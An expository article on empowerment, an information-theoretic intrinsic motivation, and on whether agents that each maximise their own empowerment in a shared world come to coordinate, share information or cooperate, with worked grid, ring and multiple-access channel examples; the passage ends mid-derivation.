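# Whether agents that maximise their own empowerment come to cooperate

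## What empowerment measures and what cooperation would mean

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can influence what that agent later senses. It is an intrinsic motivation, a quantity that a simulated animal or a robot can use to choose between situations when nobody has given it a task. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005, and most research since then has studied one agent alone in its world. A smaller body of research examines whether agents that share a world, each maximising its own empowerment, obstruct each other, ignore each other or come to cooperate.

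The original motivation came partly from board games. Other things being equal, good Othello players prefer positions that leave them more moves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), saw the same pattern in the sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee in its group and the money in a bank account, all of which give their owner more options. They wanted one formula to cover such cases. Counting the available actions would not work, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. In their formula, two results count as different only if the agent can tell them apart through its sensors, so a change that it can never perceive does not count as control.

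### From entropy to empowerment

The formula comes from information theory. Entropy, written H(X), is the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it: 1 bit for a fair coin, 3 bits for a fair eight-sided die, nothing for a coin with two heads. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X),$$

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If Y is a faithful copy of a fair coin X, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two have nothing to do with each other, it is zero.

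A channel is anything, such as a telephone line, that turns an input X into an output Y. The amount of information that gets through, called the mutual information, depends on both the channel and how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve, so it depends on the channel alone. Noise lowers capacity. A line that transmits binary digits faithfully has a capacity of 1 bit per digit, while one that flips a quarter of the digits has a capacity of about 0.19 bits, according to Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010).

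In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind, with the agent at both ends. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is the agent's sensor reading after the last of them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$E = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n}).$$

Here A stands for the action sequence, S for the sensor reading, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit of empowerment.

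In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field. The agent's actions fully determine the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose an agent on an unlimited square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13 cells (3.70 bits), and after n steps in any of 2n² + 2n + 1. Walls reduce the count. In a corner the agent can reach only three cells in one step (1.58 bits), and at the end of a blind alley only two (1 bit).

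An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as where it can go. With five steps on the open grid, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid. An immovable box blocked some paths and lowered the value near it, to 5.86 bits at the worst place. A box that the agent could push raised the value near it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end in the same cell with the box in several possible positions. When they removed this box's position from the sensor, the value was 5.93 bits everywhere.

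### Horizon and context

The horizon is the number of future steps, n, and it changes which places score well. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step values between 1 and 2.32 bits, which reflect only the walls around each cell. Ten-step values ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and were highest roughly where the average distance to the rest of the maze was shortest. An agent with a short horizon may therefore stay in a spot that an agent with a long one would leave.

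Long horizons require a lot of computation. Five possible actions at each of ten steps make nearly ten million sequences, and in a noisy world the agent needs a probability distribution of outcomes for each, plus an iterative algorithm to find the maximum. This is one reason so many of the worlds in this literature are tiny. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) still describes the maximisation as a tricky computational problem. Its approximate method works in a larger setting, the survival game Crafter, where single agents learn early in training to build houses at night when enemies appear.

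An agent's context is what it knows about the current state when it chooses an action. Capdepuy illustrates how context affects empowerment with a row of three cells, in which the agent can move left, move right or stay. In the middle cell it has three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits of empowerment, while at either end it has two outcomes and 1 bit. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and knows which one, it still has 1 bit. If it does not know, each action leads to one of two cells with equal probability, and its empowerment falls to 0.58 bits. Empowerment without context is called blind or context-free empowerment, and it can never exceed the value with context.

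A more extreme example from Capdepuy uses an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. The agent sets one input and a fair coin sets the other. An agent that cannot see the coin has no empowerment, because the output is random whatever it does. With the same gate, an agent that can see the coin has one full bit of empowerment.

### How an agent acts on the measure

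Empowerment assigns a number to a situation, and an agent needs a rule for choosing actions based on those numbers. The usual rule is greedy. The agent predicts the next state for each available action, computes the empowerment it would have there, and takes the action with the highest result. Capdepuy mentions an alternative in which the agent uses standard dynamic programming techniques to plan a whole course of action with high expected empowerment.

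*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) tests the greedy rule in a simulated world of movable blocks and spreading lava. The agent computes empowerment over 15 steps but compares only states one step away. Nearly all the agents began by building a bridge across the lava. Later, different runs produced an artificial island, a set of tunnels, and a dam with a trench. The agents also avoided dying, although the rule contained no penalty for death, because a dead agent's actions have no effect and so its empowerment is zero.

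Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. An agent that walks to the most central cell of a maze and then stands still has maximised its empowerment. Salge and colleagues stress that the action distribution that achieves the capacity is used for the calculation and differs from the one that governs the agent's behaviour. An agent therefore lowers its neighbour's empowerment by standing in a doorway the neighbour was never going to use, and raises it by opening a door that nobody ever walks through.

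### Two agents in one world

For one agent, perception and action form a loop. The state of the environment R produces the sensor reading S, the agent chooses an action A in the light of that reading, and the action and the old state together produce the next state. Capdepuy adds a second agent with sensor T and action B:

```
R(t) --> S(t) --> A(t) --+
                         |
R(t) --------------------+--> R(t+1) --> S(t+1) and T(t+1)
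                         |
R(t) --> T(t) --> B(t) --+
```

Both agents' actions affect the next state of the environment, which each agent then senses. The first agent's empowerment is still the channel capacity from its own actions to its own later sensor reading, but the second agent now affects that capacity.

One is interference, where the action B takes at the same moment changes the outcome of A's action. The XOR gate is an example if B's action replaces the hidden coin. A has 1 bit of empowerment when B always does the same thing, but no control over the output when B acts at random and A cannot see B's action. Interference can occur even if the environment has no memory.

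The other is shared control, which works through lasting changes. B occupies a cell or moves a block, and A then has more or fewer options. Most interesting worlds contain both interference and shared control, but Capdepuy studies them separately. He isolates shared control by making the agents take turns, so that no two actions coincide, and isolates interference by using environments that keep no trace of the past.

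*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) points out that when an agent has rebuilt its surroundings to its own advantage, a similar agent that replaces it also benefits. The paper extrapolates from this to a group that would restructure its world for the common good, as insects build a hive. This extrapolation depends on whether the newcomers have similar bodies and whether there is room for everyone. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, predicts more friction, because other agents' behaviour makes the results of one's own actions less predictable and agents may have to defend the places where they have most control. It also suggests that agents could tacitly divide the world, each keeping to its own toy. The simulations support some of each paper's conjectures about groups.

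### Coordination, equilibrium and three questions

In this literature, coordination means only statistical dependence between two agents' actions, measured by the mutual information I(A;B). Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *Two Agents Acting as One*, use a similar informational measure for two agents that must reach a joint configuration, and find that the coordination the agents need depends on how much information they obtain from their environment. Two agents that obey the same traffic light are coordinated in this sense, whether or not either gains by it. Two agents using separate toys may both do well even if their actions are independent. Cooperation in the everyday sense involves a benefit to someone else, so a claim about it needs to consider both agents' empowerment as well as the correlation between their actions.

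A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Such an equilibrium can leave every agent with less than it could have had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents can each either hold back or spread out over a small territory. If both hold back, each has 3 bits of empowerment. If only one spreads out, it has 4 bits and the other has 1. If both spread out, each has 2. Spreading out is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so two selfish maximisers both spread out and get 2 bits each, although they would each have 3 if both held back.

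In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) compute the empowerment of several agents at once by treating the others' possible actions as noise in each agent's channel. They adjust each agent's distribution of hypothetical actions in turn until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution further, which is a Nash equilibrium. But the agents choose their actual moves by a separate greedy rule, under which each agent temporarily assumes that the others do nothing. An equilibrium in the calculation therefore does not establish that the agents' behaviour is also an equilibrium.

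Whether empowerment maximisers cooperate is three separate questions, which the literature often treats as one. The first is whether coordination increases what agents can jointly bring about. The second is whether agents that each raise only their own empowerment find that coordination. The third is whether the arrangement is stable if one agent has to give up options, by restricting its own range of action or accepting a less empowered state, so that another's empowerment rises.

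If coordination enlarges joint control, the channel from the agents' actions to the environment has a higher maximum information flow when the actions can be correlated than when they must be independent. That maximum is taken over all possible patterns of joint behaviour, including patterns that no selfish agent would adopt or that the agents have no common signal to arrange. It also measures the pair's total control, which can increase even if one agent loses.

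Agents that selfishly maximise their own empowerment can end up with far less of it than is possible. In Capdepuy's simulation, a thousand agents on a grid took turns moving greedily towards situations of higher empowerment for themselves. They ended with between 0.53 and 0.60 bits each, little better than the 0.40 bits of an unorganised crowd, whereas behaviour evolved for the empowerment of the whole group had achieved 1.38 bits with the same sensor. His explanation is that an agent that moves to a better position may take away its neighbours' room to move. This result applies to one kind of world and may not hold in others. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* (2012) reports that systems driven by informational quantities tend, under some conditions, to produce coordinated behaviour spontaneously.

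Reaching a good arrangement also doesn't mean that agents will stay in it. In the invented example, the two agents with 3 bits each are as well off as they can jointly be, but either could have 4 by spreading out. Shah and colleagues also simulate an altruistic policy, under which an agent acts to raise the empowerment of a named other agent instead of its own. The experimenters impose this policy, so the simulation can show what happens when one agent gives way to another, but not whether an agent free to choose would keep doing so.

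## What an agent gains from information about the other

To coordinate, two agents need information, which can come from a common signal or from what each perceives of the other. In an early experiment, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv measured how much perceiving the other adds to an agent's empowerment. Their paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), examines the conditions under which two agents gain by collaborating. They defined the gain as a rise in both agents' empowerment, so the agents had no task and received no reward.

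### Two agents on an eight-by-eight grid

The experiment takes place on an 8-by-8 grid of squares whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each agent has a rigid body that never turns. At every step both agents move one square horizontally or vertically, and a move fails if it would make the bodies overlap.

The experimenters gave the agents L-shaped bodies of different sizes, plus a body of size 0 that cannot collide with anything. They also varied what the agents sensed. Each agent always sensed its own position, which takes 6 bits on this grid, and it also sensed between 0 and 6 bits of the other agent's position. When it sensed 1 to 5 of those bits, the experimenters averaged the results over every choice of which bits to hide. They also added noise by replacing each bit with a random value 20% of the time, so about one bit in ten was wrong.

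They then computed one-step blind empowerment, in which each agent moves without information about its own position or the other's. The calculation covered every pair of starting positions and every pair of moves. They doubled the number of samples with each extra bit to keep the sampling error equal across conditions.

Agents of size 0 gained nothing from sensing each other. Agents that could collide gained more with each bit they sensed of the other's position, but colliding without sensing did not help. Empowerment rose with body size, but in further runs it fell again when the bodies were so large that the agents could hardly move. L-shaped agents with arms of unequal length had markedly higher empowerment than those with equal arms. Capdepuy and colleagues concluded that agents gain only if they constrain each other's actions and also get information about each other.

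All of these values are very small. The scale of the published graph ends at 0.016 bits, whereas an agent with noiseless sensors that knew its own position and had the grid to itself would have 2 bits, because its four moves lead to four different squares. Noise explains only part of the difference; the agents also rarely touch. If each agent occupied one square, one of them stood still and there were no noise, the moving agent would be directly to the left of the other in only one of 63 possible arrangements, and its blind empowerment would be 2/63, or about 0.03 bits. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which conditions matter than about how much they matter.

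### Why an obstacle can raise empowerment

Agents gain by getting in each other's way because a blind agent alone in a world without edges has no empowerment. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere. After a move left or right, it is still equally likely to be anywhere, so the next sensor reading is unrelated to the move and the capacity is zero. An obstacle changes this because some moves now fail. An agent that has just tried to move left is more likely than before to be pressed against the obstacle's right-hand side, and a sensor that registers the positions of both the agent and the obstacle can detect this.

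Capdepuy isolated the effect in his 2010 thesis using a much smaller world, a ring of six sites. Agent A occupies one site and can move left, move right or stay. Agent B occupies between zero and five neighbouring sites and never moves, so there is no interference. A is equally likely to start on any free site. In the simplest version, A's later sensor reading gives both positions exactly.

If A knows the full state before it acts, its empowerment is easy to count. With no B on the ring, A always has three possible outcomes and log2 3 = 1.58 bits. With a B of one site, five sites are free. On the three that do not touch B, A still has 1.58 bits. On the two beside B, moving towards B has the same result as staying, which leaves two outcomes and 1 bit. The average is

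$$\frac{3 \times 1.58 + 2 \times 1}{5} \approx 1.35 \text{ bits.}$$

In the blind case, if B occupies two sites and leaves four free in a row, A doesn't know which of the four it starts on. If A moves left, it ends on the leftmost free site half the time, because it either arrives from the next site or is already there and B blocks it. It ends on each of the two middle sites a quarter of the time and never on the rightmost. Moving right gives the mirror image. If A uses both moves equally often, all four sites are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 2 bits. Knowing the move reduces this to 1.5 bits, and the difference of 0.5 bits is A's blind empowerment. Staying put adds nothing, since it leaves A equally likely to be on any of the four sites. With m free sites in a row, the same calculation gives 2/m bits for any m of two or more.

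| Sites B occupies | Sites free for A | Empowerment if A knows the full state (bits) | Blind empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These values follow from the rules of the ring by counting, and they reproduce the pattern that Capdepuy found numerically. An informed agent's empowerment falls with every site that B occupies, while a blind agent's rises until B leaves it a single site. When B occupies four sites, the two values are equal, because moving left always takes A to one of the two free sites and moving right always takes it to the other, so A gains nothing from knowing its starting point.

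B makes the outcome of A's moves depend less on a starting point that A doesn't know. It gives A no new options, since the blind agent never does better than the informed one. An agent that knows the state is best off with the ring to itself. This is why the two conditions in the 2007 paper are necessary only for blind agents that start at random. Capdepuy notes in the thesis that if starting positions were unevenly distributed, even an agent with nothing to collide with would have some blind empowerment.

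### How much the other's position is worth

The blind agent on the ring has to sense both positions afterwards. If its sensor reports only its own position or only B's, its one-step empowerment is zero, whatever the size of B. A sensor that reports both positions, but replaces the reading with a random one 90% of the time, still gives more empowerment than a perfect sensor for A's position alone. Capdepuy compares this to the XOR gate with the hidden coin.

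If A knows only B's position before it acts, its empowerment stays at the blind value. Knowing only its own position helps A almost as much as knowing the full state. With a one-site B, it gives A about 1.32 bits, compared with 1.35 for the full state. Knowing B's position as well adds the remaining 0.03 bits, because A can then tell in advance which of its moves B will block and choose accordingly. Advance information about the other agent therefore adds little for an agent that knows its own position and will see the result of its move.

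B does not need to be an agent for any of this, since it stands still throughout and a crate of the same size would have the same effect. A fixed wall would be even more useful. In a corridor with five sites and a wall at each end, A has the same 0.40 bits of blind empowerment that a one-site B gives it on the ring, but it needs to sense only its own position. On the ring it must also sense B, which could be anywhere. The 2007 agents both moved, but their simultaneous moves were drawn from every possible combination and did not respond to anything. The experiment shows that an obstacle is useful to an agent that can sense its location, which is a weaker result than showing that another agent's company is useful.

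The value of the obstacle also depends on the horizon. Without B on the ring, blind empowerment remains zero however many steps A takes. With a one-site B, blind empowerment comes close to the maximum of log2 5, or 2.32 bits, in five steps and reaches it in six. Four moves to the right bring A up against B from any free site. A then knows its position relative to B and can use the remaining two steps to stay there or move back one or two sites. Four moves to the left do the same from the other side, so A can choose any of the five free sites. At this horizon, a larger B only reduces the number of free sites. Capdepuy concluded that agents with longer horizons should generally prefer positions further away from others.

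Poor senses have the opposite effect. In another version, A's context was its previous sensor reading. With a perfect sensor for its own position, A was most empowered when B was absent. With a sensor for both positions that gave a random reading 70% of the time, A was most empowered when B occupied four of the six sites. Capdepuy also tried a local sensor that registers only whether something is on the neighbouring sites to the left and right. An agent with this sensor has no empowerment when it is alone, because the sensor has nothing to register. Salge and colleagues explain in a similar way why structure in large groups can benefit the agents in it, since structure gives the surroundings features that produce different sensor readings.

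An agent may gain empowerment from having another agent nearby if it knows little about its own situation, plans only one step ahead or can perceive only its neighbours. An agent with good information tends to lose empowerment instead. Shah and colleagues model only this loss because they treat other agents' actions as noise.

### Sensing, sharing and communicating

Capdepuy and colleagues argued from their grid experiment that, if empowerment drives behaviour, it is an advantage for agents to share information and interact, and that this would be "a natural drive toward collective behaviour". But no agent in the experiment chooses anything. The experimenters fixed the bodies and the number of bits, and the calculation covered all positions and moves. The results rank a set of conditions by the empowerment they allow. They do not show that agents would bring about the better conditions, which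 the argument requires.

Blind empowerment could not guide such a choice from moment to moment in any case, because it gives one number for the whole grid and so cannot favour a square next to the other agent over a square far away. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on information-theoretic measures of collective behaviour, points out that blind empowerment measures only an agent's general ability, and that an agent must be able to tell different states of the environment apart to act on empowerment. Blind empowerment could still have an effect over generations. Capdepuy and colleagues mention that empowerment can guide the evolution of an agent's sensors and actuators, and given their results, selection for blind empowerment would put some pressure on agents to evolve sensors that detect others, at least if the agents are blind to their own situation.

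But sensing another agent is different from giving it information. The 2007 paper uses "share" for both, because each agent receives the same number of bits about the other. A's one-step empowerment does not depend on what B senses, so it would have been the same if the experimenters had switched off B's view of A. A selfish maximiser in this world therefore benefits from sensing the other agent and is indifferent to being sensed. Both agents gain only because the experimenters gave them the same senses.

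Sensing, sharing information and communicating are distinct activities. An agent senses another when its own sensors register something about it, whatever the other does. An agent shares information when it makes available something it could have kept back. It communicates when it also selects a signal based on what it knows, and another agent's behaviour depends on that signal. The agents in the experiment only sense each other. Capdepuy and colleagues note when they introduce the idea that the shared information need not come from intentional communication and may be something that one agent perceives about the other.

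An agent can benefit from sensing another without any sharing. *Digested information, a non-semantic motivation for agent-agent interaction* gives a general argument for this. An agent pursuing its own goals must obtain information relevant to them, and its actions then reveal some of that information, often more densely than the rest of the environment does. A similar agent nearby can benefit by watching. The observed agent has not decided to help and may not even notice that it is being watched.

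An agent gains from being sensed only if the other agent responds to what it senses and that response affects the first agent within its horizon. If B sees A approaching, it might step aside, and A gains, or it might take the site A was heading for, and A loses. Neither can happen in the 2007 experiment, which has one step and no responses.

### Agents that can inform or withhold

A direct test would let empowerment maximisers choose between informing each other and keeping quiet, with a penalty for one of the two. No published study appears to have done this, though several have tested something similar.

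*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes how communication could raise empowerment. Two agents take turns to send a message and wait for the answer. If B always gives a different, predictable answer to each of A's messages, A controls what it will hear next, and its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of messages, or 3 bits for eight messages. B gains equally when its turn comes. The messages need no meaning, so both agents can reach the maximum by exchanging arbitrary symbols without achieving anything else together. The paper also conjectures that an agent short of energy might refuse to answer, which would lower the other's empowerment. It proposes experiments that compare agents with no communication, local messages and a global broadcast, but reports no results from them.

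Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, trained a speaker that cannot move and a listener that has to reach one of several landmarks. The listener can learn which landmark is the right one only from the speaker's messages. The researchers added a form of transfer empowerment to the listener's reward: the channel capacity from the speaker's actions to the listener's later actions. (The more usual definition uses the other agent's later sensor state.) In a hard version, with six landmarks, five symbols and obstacles that only the speaker could see, the listener reached its target in 61.1% of episodes, compared with 40.5% for MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together. It hit obstacles in 31.1% of episodes, compared with 49.4% for MADDPG. In an easy version with one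 symbol per landmark, the two methods performed about equally, at 91.1% and 92.0%.

The extra term thus helped the listener pay attention when messages were hard to interpret. This result gives little evidence about whether agents would willingly share information. Both agents received the same team reward for bringing the listener close to the target, so the speaker had no reason to withhold anything. Van der Heiden and colleagues also note that the speaker could do little to raise this form of empowerment, since nothing blocked its messages.

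*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can be trained to withhold information as well as share it. The agent, Alice, knows which goal carries the reward, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, on her own reward plus a multiple β of the mutual information between the goal and her actions, or between the goal and the states she visits. She learns to reveal the goal through her behaviour if β is positive and to conceal it if β is negative. In two simple games, Bob earned more when Alice had been trained to reveal the goal and less when she had been trained to conceal it. Alice did not decide which to do, because the experimenters set the sign of β in advance, according to whether Bob was a friend or a foe. Her objective also did not include empowerment.

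The closest study, *Cooperation and antagonism in information exchange in a growth scenario* (Burgos and Polani, 2015), replaces empowerment with growth. It models two species of bacteria that live on the same resource. The environment is in one of four equally likely states, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and each species can sense only one of the two bits. A single cell senses its bit with 85% accuracy, which gives it 0.39 bits of information. A message from a second cell of its own species adds 0.21 bits, while one from a cell of the other species adds 0.39, because it concerns the bit that the receiver cannot sense. Populations with better information grow faster. A population that knows nothing about the environment halves at each step, while one that knows the state exactly doubles.

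Cells always inform their own species in this model. Each species decides at each of two steps whether to inform the other as well, and its payoff is its growth rate afterwards. Sending information does not directly lower the sender's payoff, but it helps the other species grow. The other species then has more cells sensing the environment and can later send back better information, but it also eats more of the common resource.

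Burgos and Polani computed the payoffs for 250 by 250 combinations of population density and 300 levels of the resource. With plentiful resources, sharing was weakly dominant, meaning it never did worse than withholding and sometimes did better, whatever the other species did. In severe scarcity, withholding was strictly dominant, meaning it always did better. In a region between these, the best choice depended on what the other species did. The model is idealised, since the species understand each other's signals perfectly and choose as if they could foresee exactly how populations and resources will develop.

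The problem may have the same structure for empowerment as for growth rate, but the two quantities differ, so the threshold between sharing and withholding information cannot simply carry over. A selfish agent maximising its empowerment on a grid would also lose nothing just by revealing its position. It would lose empowerment later, if a neighbour used that information to take up room. This loss could be close to zero on an uncrowded grid, but on a crowded one it might exceed anything the neighbour could offer in return.

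## Acting at the same moment: how much coordination adds to joint control

Two agents that move at the same moment cannot respond to each other's moves, so any match between their actions has to come from something both knew beforehand. In *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv worked out how much such matching can add to a pair's influence on the world. They used the multiple-access channel, a standard model from communication engineering in which two senders transmit to one receiver at the same time.

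### Two actions and one outcome

In the model, one agent chooses an action A, the other chooses an action B, and the two actions together determine the next state of the environment, R, either completely or with some noise. The environment always starts in the same state, the analysis covers a single step, and both agents sense R perfectly. Perfect sensing makes the results an upper limit, because a sensor reading cannot contain more information about the actions than R does.

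The model also has a common variable C, which stands for everything both agents know before they act. It could be a shared memory or a traffic light. Each agent chooses its action based on C, without seeing the other's choice.

```
       +--> A --+
C -----|        |--> R
       +--> B --+
```

If the agents ignore C, their actions are independent. The most information that they can then carry into the environment is the independent capacity,

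$$C_{\text{ind}} = \max_{p(a)\,p(b)} I(A,B;R).$$

If C can correlate their actions in any way at all, the maximum runs over every joint distribution, which gives the joint capacity,

$$C_{\text{joint}} = \max_{p(a,b)} I(A,B;R).$$

Independent choices are a special case of joint ones, so the capacity with joint choices is at least as large as the capacity with independent choices. The difference is the most that coordination can add to what the pair controls.

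The joint capacity is easy to compute because it treats the pair as a single agent whose actions are pairs of actions. The independent capacity is much harder to compute. Mixing two patterns of behaviour in which the agents act independently usually produces one in which they don't, so the standard optimisation methods don't work. Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues (2022) note in *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* that nobody has an efficient general algorithm for it and that one probably does not exist.

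### Adding up two binary actions

One example in the paper is small enough to work by hand. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and R is the sum. Engineers call this the binary erasure channel because a sum of 1 doesn't show which agent chose 1.

The actions fully determine the sum, so the information they transmit is the entropy of R. Suppose each agent tosses its own fair coin. The sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. No other independent strategies do better, so this is the independent capacity.

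Three outcomes could carry log2 3 = 1.585 bits if they were equally likely. To make them so, the agents must both choose 0 a third of the time, both choose 1 a third of the time, and differ in each of the two possible ways a sixth of the time. Each agent's own action is still a fair coin, but the two now match on two occasions out of three instead of one out of two. The coordination that this requires is

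$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B) = 1 + 1 - 1.918 \approx 0.082 \text{ bits,}$$

and the gain in capacity is 1.585 − 1.5, or about 0.085 bits.

Coordination lets the two agents produce the existing outcomes more evenly, but it doesn't make new ones possible. Independent agents already produce 0, 1 and 2, but they produce 1 too often. In any deterministic channel with a single step, independent agents can reach every outcome that some pair of actions leads to, as long as each agent uses the right action some of the time. Once all outcomes are equally likely, coordination can't increase joint control any further.

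The gain of 0.085 bits is slightly larger than the 0.082 bits of coordination that produced it. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv had expected the gain not to exceed the amount of coordination, and in most of the channels they examined it did not. They did not explain the exception, but suggested that the agents might somehow be using the shared information twice.

For this channel a short calculation accounts for it. Let the agents match with probability 1/2 + δ, with 0 and 1 equally likely when they do. The sum reveals whether they matched, which is worth 1 − I(A;B) bits. When they did match, it also reveals which action they chose, which is worth one more bit. Together,

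$$H(R) = 1.5 + \delta - I(A;B).$$

For small δ, the coordination I(A;B) grows with the square of δ, so the first increases in δ require very little coordination. Agents that match 51% of the time have a coordination of 0.0003 bits and gain 0.0097 bits of joint control, over thirty times as much. The gain peaks when δ is 1/6, where the two quantities happen to be nearly equal. Beyond that the gain shrinks, and agents that match more than about 82% of the time have less joint control than if they had ignored each other. If they always match, their joint control falls to 1 bit.

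Information theorists have proved that a very small amount of coordination generally produces a disproportionately large gain in capacity. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*, add a "cooperation facilitator" to the channel, which receives part of what each sender will transmit and sends each a short instruction. In every channel with finitely many symbols where senders have a higher capacity acting jointly than independently, the gain rises infinitely steeply as the amount of instruction increases from zero. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the $k$-user MAC* (2016) extends the result to more senders for a particular family of channels.

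### Which agent has the control

A total for the pair does not show how the agents share it. For that, the paper uses a capacity region, the set of all pairs of rates that the two agents can achieve together, where an agent's rate is the information that its own action carries into the environment. A pair of rates (R_A, R_B) is in the region if some pattern of behaviour satisfies

$$R_A \le I(A;R|C), \qquad R_B \le I(B;R|C), \qquad R_A + R_B \le I(A,B;R|C).$$

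Conditioning on C means that information both agents already had does not count towards either agent's rate. The usual region in telecommunications instead conditions each rate on the other sender's signal, and the paper also analyses that region. The version with C is closer to the case of two animals or robots, because an agent cannot see another's simultaneous move.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv sort channels into three classes according to what coordination does to the capacities and the region.

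In a non-interfering channel, each agent acts on its own part of the environment. If R is a record of both binary actions, each agent has 1 bit whatever the other does, and the pair has 2. Coordination can only lower this total. If B copies A, R records the same bit twice and the pair has only 1.

In a weakly interfering channel, coordination leaves the total unchanged but allows new ways of dividing it. In the XOR gate, for example, R is 1 when the two actions differ, and the joint and independent capacities are both 1 bit. If both agents choose their actions by tossing fair coins, they achieve this total, but neither has any control of its own. In his thesis, Capdepuy uses "synergy" for information that the two actions carry jointly but neither carries alone. If B instead keeps its action fixed, the whole bit goes to A.

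A common signal, such as a coin flip, lets the agents take turns. On heads, B holds still and A acts freely, and on tails they swap. Each agent then has a full bit of control half the time, or 0.5 bits on average. Without a signal, the most they can have equally is about 0.21 bits each, which they reach if each uses one of its two actions about one time in eight. Turn-taking more than doubles this equal share, while creating only 0.12 bits of dependence between the two actions.

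In a strongly interfering channel, the joint capacity is higher than the independent capacity. The paper's example is the "totalistic" channel, so called because only the number of 1s matters. If both agents choose the same action, the output R takes that value, and if they differ, R is random. Independent agents differ half the time and achieve 0.5 bits, while agents that always match avoid the noise and achieve 1 bit, using a full bit of coordination. Always matching is also the only way for the pair to produce a particular sequence of outputs without error.

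Taking turns helps the individual agents less in this channel than in the XOR gate. An agent has at most 0.32 bits when its partner holds still, so equal turns give each agent 0.16. Both do better by acting freely all the time, which gives each 0.19. The common signal helps only with unequal divisions. If it switches the pair between "both act" and "only A acts", A has about 0.26 bits and B about 0.09. Without the signal, strategies that give A 0.25 bits give B only about 0.06.

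| Channel | Independent capacity (bits) | Joint capacity (bits) | Best equal rates without a signal (bits each) | Best equal rates with a signal (bits each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Binary erasure (sum) | 1.5 | 1.585 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Totalistic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The binary erasure channel does not fit neatly into this scheme. Under the 2012 definition, a channel is strongly interfering only if coordination raises the joint capacity and a common signal enlarges the region. In his thesis, Capdepuy had found by sampling strategies that the signal does not enlarge the erasure channel's region. Each agent can have 0.52 bits with or without it. Yet coordination raised this channel's total by more than the amount of coordination itself, so the extra control cannot go to the individual agents.

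Rates also differ from empowerment because they count only what the agents actually send. When both agents in the XOR gate hold still, either could flip the output by moving, so each has 1 bit of empowerment and the two values add up to twice the joint capacity. Van der Heiden and colleagues, who propose the joint capacity as a training signal under the name "joint empowerment", point out that it is an upper bound on each agent's own empowerment. It does not bound the sum of the two. Agents that share an XOR gate have to divide its one bit only when both want to use it.

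### What is left without the common signal

The control that coordination adds turns out to be information about the common signal. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv show this by asking how much the pair can carry into the environment beyond what was already in C. The quantity is

$$\max I(A,B;R|C) = C_{\text{ind}}.$$

Given the value of C, the two actions are independent, because nothing else links them. The environment has no memory and does not depend on C, so for each value of C the agents face the same channel and can achieve at most its independent capacity. The average over the values of C cannot exceed that capacity either. So however the agents use their signal, they can add no more information of their own than two agents without a shared signal.

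The erasure channel makes this concrete. The total splits into two parts,

$$I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C).$$

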